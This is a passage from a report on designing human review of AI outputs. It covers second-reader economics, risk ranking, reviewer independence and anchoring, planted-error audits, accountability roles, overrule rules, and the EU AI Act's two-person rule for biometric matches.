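| What the second person reads | Extra faults caught, independent errors | Reads per extra fault | Extra faults caught, high dependence | Reads per extra fault |
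|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 2,000 | 29 | 69 | 14 | 139 |
| Remaining 8,000 | 19 | 417 | 10 | 833 |
| All 10,000 | 48 | 208 | 24 | 417 |

If a read takes 3 minutes, re-reading the riskiest outputs takes about 3.5 hours per extra fault caught when the readers' errors are independent, and about 7 hours when they are highly dependent. If a missed fault causes 10 hours of work, re-reading these outputs is worthwhile in both cases.

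If errors are independent, each fault in the remaining 8,000 outputs takes nearly 21 hours to find, which is a poor use of reviewers' time. The average for reading everything is about 10.4 hours per fault, which looks close to worthwhile because it includes the faults that are quicker to find. An organisation deciding whether to extend its second reviews should therefore look at the time needed to find each additional fault, not the average over all of them.

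The saving depends on whether the risk ranking works. If the ranking were no better than chance, the 2,000 selected outputs would contain only 20% of the faults. The second reader would catch about 10 of them, or one per 208 reads, which is the same rate as reading every output.

Yorke's experiment shows that such a ranking can depend heavily on how the model is set up. Yorke extracted a score from each AI answer and marked the answer for human review if the score was below 0.99. Under the default set-up, this marked 36% of the answers, including about 65% of all those that differed from the human coding. When the model reasoned step by step, the same threshold marked only 0.9% of answers, although the model was about as accurate. Across all eight set-ups, the share marked for review ranged from 0.9% to 41%.

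Part of the problem may be that the software sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. An organisation might not notice such a scoring error, because a short review queue can look like a sign that few outputs are faulty. Reading a random sample of the outputs ranked as safe would help estimate how many faults the ranking misses.

An AI could also do the second read and send only its objections to people. If it missed 20% of faults, independently of the first reader, and wrongly flagged 5% of sound outputs, it would raise about 533 objections to outputs that the first reader had passed, and 48 of them would be correct. People checking only these objections would do about 11 reads per extra fault caught if they upheld all the correct ones, and about 44 if they wrongly dismissed three quarters of the correct ones. Both figures are lower than the 69 for re-reading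 the riskiest outputs. The calculation leaves out the cost of the AI, and the advantage would shrink if the AI and the first reader tended to miss the same faults.

Human review can also use up most of the time an AI saves. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task, GPT-5 took about 4.5, and reviewing the result took 109. Even if every draft were perfect, one review would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times. A second review of the same length would cut that to 1.8.

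### Should reviewers judge before seeing another verdict?

There is good evidence that seeing an earlier verdict influences the next reviewer. There is only weak evidence that having reviewers make their own judgment first prevents this, since Pesapane's radiologists often gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

An organisation could instead keep both original verdicts and have a third person settle disagreements, as in English screening. It is unclear how well this would work for documents, because two reviewers may disagree about dozens of details rather than one decision.

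*DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software for assessing documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the software shows them the AI's. It then displays the two side by side, with the passages that support the AI's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software on one research paper but did not test whether it helped reviewers find more errors. Because a person must still evaluate each document in full, an organisation would have to justify using the software by better decisions rather than time saved.

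When the AI has written the document, reviewers can't avoid seeing its answer, but the second reviewer doesn't need to see the first reviewer's corrections. Both could mark up separate copies of the original draft, with the sources attached, and compare them afterwards. This takes more work than having a supervisor skim a corrected version, so it makes most sense for documents in which a missed error would have serious consequences.

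For an AI reviewer, the simplest method is to leave earlier verdicts out of its instructions. Lijo cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which AI judges stayed anchored on earlier scores even after being warned to disregard them. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied AI code review and found that removing misleading background information restored the AI's ability to find faults, while warnings did not. Together with Lijo's own result, these findings make a reasonable case for withholding such information instead of telling an AI to ignore it.

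### Who should answer for what?

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They found that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template for writing these things down, which they tried on four cases, including an AI used in hiring. Listing the roles in the hiring case revealed that two people formally oversaw the system and that each might leave the responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues did not test whether closing this gap leads to fewer bad hiring decisions.

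A recruiter might be responsible for checking that the AI's summary of each applicant matches the application, and a department head for checking that the selection criteria suit the job. Each should sign for a specific check, such as "compared all qualifications with the application", because signing a box marked "approved" wouldn't commit either of them to opening the application.

A named reviewer also needs enough time and power to do the job, because otherwise naming them mainly determines who gets blamed. Gaube and colleagues warn that some oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and that productivity targets can reward accepting AI outputs quickly.

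### Does individual feedback help?

Individual feedback has better experimental support than clearer job descriptions. In the simulated chemical plants, people who expected feedback on their own performance checked more, though the effect may not last in a workplace.

To give reviewers feedback, an organisation has to find out what they missed, either by auditing a sample of finished work or by planting known errors. A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. With 60 planted errors, it falls to about 10 points. A handful of tests is therefore too few for ranking staff, but it can still show a reviewer what kind of fault to look for.

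Giving both reviewers the same planted errors also shows how strongly their misses are correlated, provided the second reviewer gets the uncorrected version.

The share of planted errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on the kind of error. In Lijo's test, when the AI reviewer made at least one lookup, it caught 89% of the errors in which a figure came from another company in the same brief, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds, such as transposed digits. A company's figure that appears twice in a table is easy to notice. Errors that an AI has really made would be a better test, because planted errors can be unusually easy to find.

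Audits also give the organisation a current error rate to share with reviewers. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment checked far too little when its instructions understated the error rate. People may respond less strongly, but a reviewer who knows only the vendor's advertised accuracy has a poor basis for deciding how long to spend on a draft.

### Should reviewers look for different errors?

Audit experiments provide moderate evidence that people of different ranks notice different errors. But if the work were strictly divided, no one else would be looking for the errors a reviewer missed. A sensible compromise is to give each reviewer a list of required checks but let anyone object to anything.

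Such lists could be based on the three questions Wang and colleagues propose for examining a review: whether the evidence supports a claim, whether the reviewer has understood the work correctly, and whether a fault is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision. A reviewer can check a claim against a source, but must judge how much a fault should count. In Wang and colleagues' demonstration, the AI inferred a score of 6 from a critique whose author had given the paper a 3.

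AI reviewers look most promising for checks that have a definite answer. An AI could compare every figure in a report with its source, while a person considers whether the conclusion is fair and whether something important is missing. Lijo's results support using AI to check the figures, provided that it actually looks them up. The case for giving the other questions to a person rests mainly on an analogy with auditing, and that person will still need the source documents to notice what the draft left out.

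### Who should be able to overrule whom?

Breast screening provides strong evidence that the arrangement of reviewers affects results. The people who made the final decision dismissed many correct flags from radiographers and from an AI, but prevented far more false alarms.

The best rule therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If an AI drafts instructions for a dangerous drug, a hospital might let any reviewer's objection stop the instructions until someone has resolved it. For an internal newsletter, the editor can make the decision. Evidence from screening can't show which rule other work needs, because the harms of a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall have no direct equivalent in most documents.

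Wang and colleagues argue that someone who criticises a paper should not be the only one to decide how much the criticism counts. In their demonstration, an experienced conference chair saw the scores and the AI's objections and then made the decision. The chair rejected the paper, as the conference had, and found the task neither easier nor harder than usual. This shows that the arrangement is workable, but not that it improves decisions.

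A similar separation could help with AI drafts. The person who corrected a draft has an interest in defending it, so someone else should decide whether to dismiss an objection to it, and should give a reason and cite the evidence. The organisation can then audit a sample of the dismissals. If it re-examines 100 of 500 dismissed AI objections and finds that 4 of those objections were correct, about 20 of the 500 probably were.

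Reviewers also need to be able to object in practice. Gaube and colleagues list permissions, skills and willingness to act among the conditions for effective intervention. A junior employee who notices an invented source but can't stop the document from going out adds little protection.

### What does the EU's two-person rule require?

The EU's AI Act requires two human reviewers only for certain AI systems that identify people from biometric data, for example by comparing faces on a stadium's cameras with photographs of banned supporters. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance software provider. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum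 where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Organisations don't have to comply with the rule until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date for this category of high-risk systems. These obligations were originally due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

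The rule that both people must confirm a match is designed to prevent false identifications. Suppose each reviewer would confirm 10% of the AI's false matches. If they err independently, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but under high dependence both will confirm 5.5%. But the rule also lets either person reject a correct match. If each would do so 10% of the time, an independent pair would reject 19% of correct matches.

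The protection the rule gives therefore depends on what "separately" means, which the paragraph does not define. It could mean that neither reviewer may see the other's decision, or only that each must examine the match and record a decision. Under the looser reading, the second reviewer could see the first's confirmation before looking at the photographs.

Even two reviewers who never communicate would usually know that the AI had proposed the match, and they might see the same confidence score. To get more independent judgements, an organisation could show each reviewer the camera image with several similar faces, without marking the AI's choice, and ask which face, if any, belongs to the same person.
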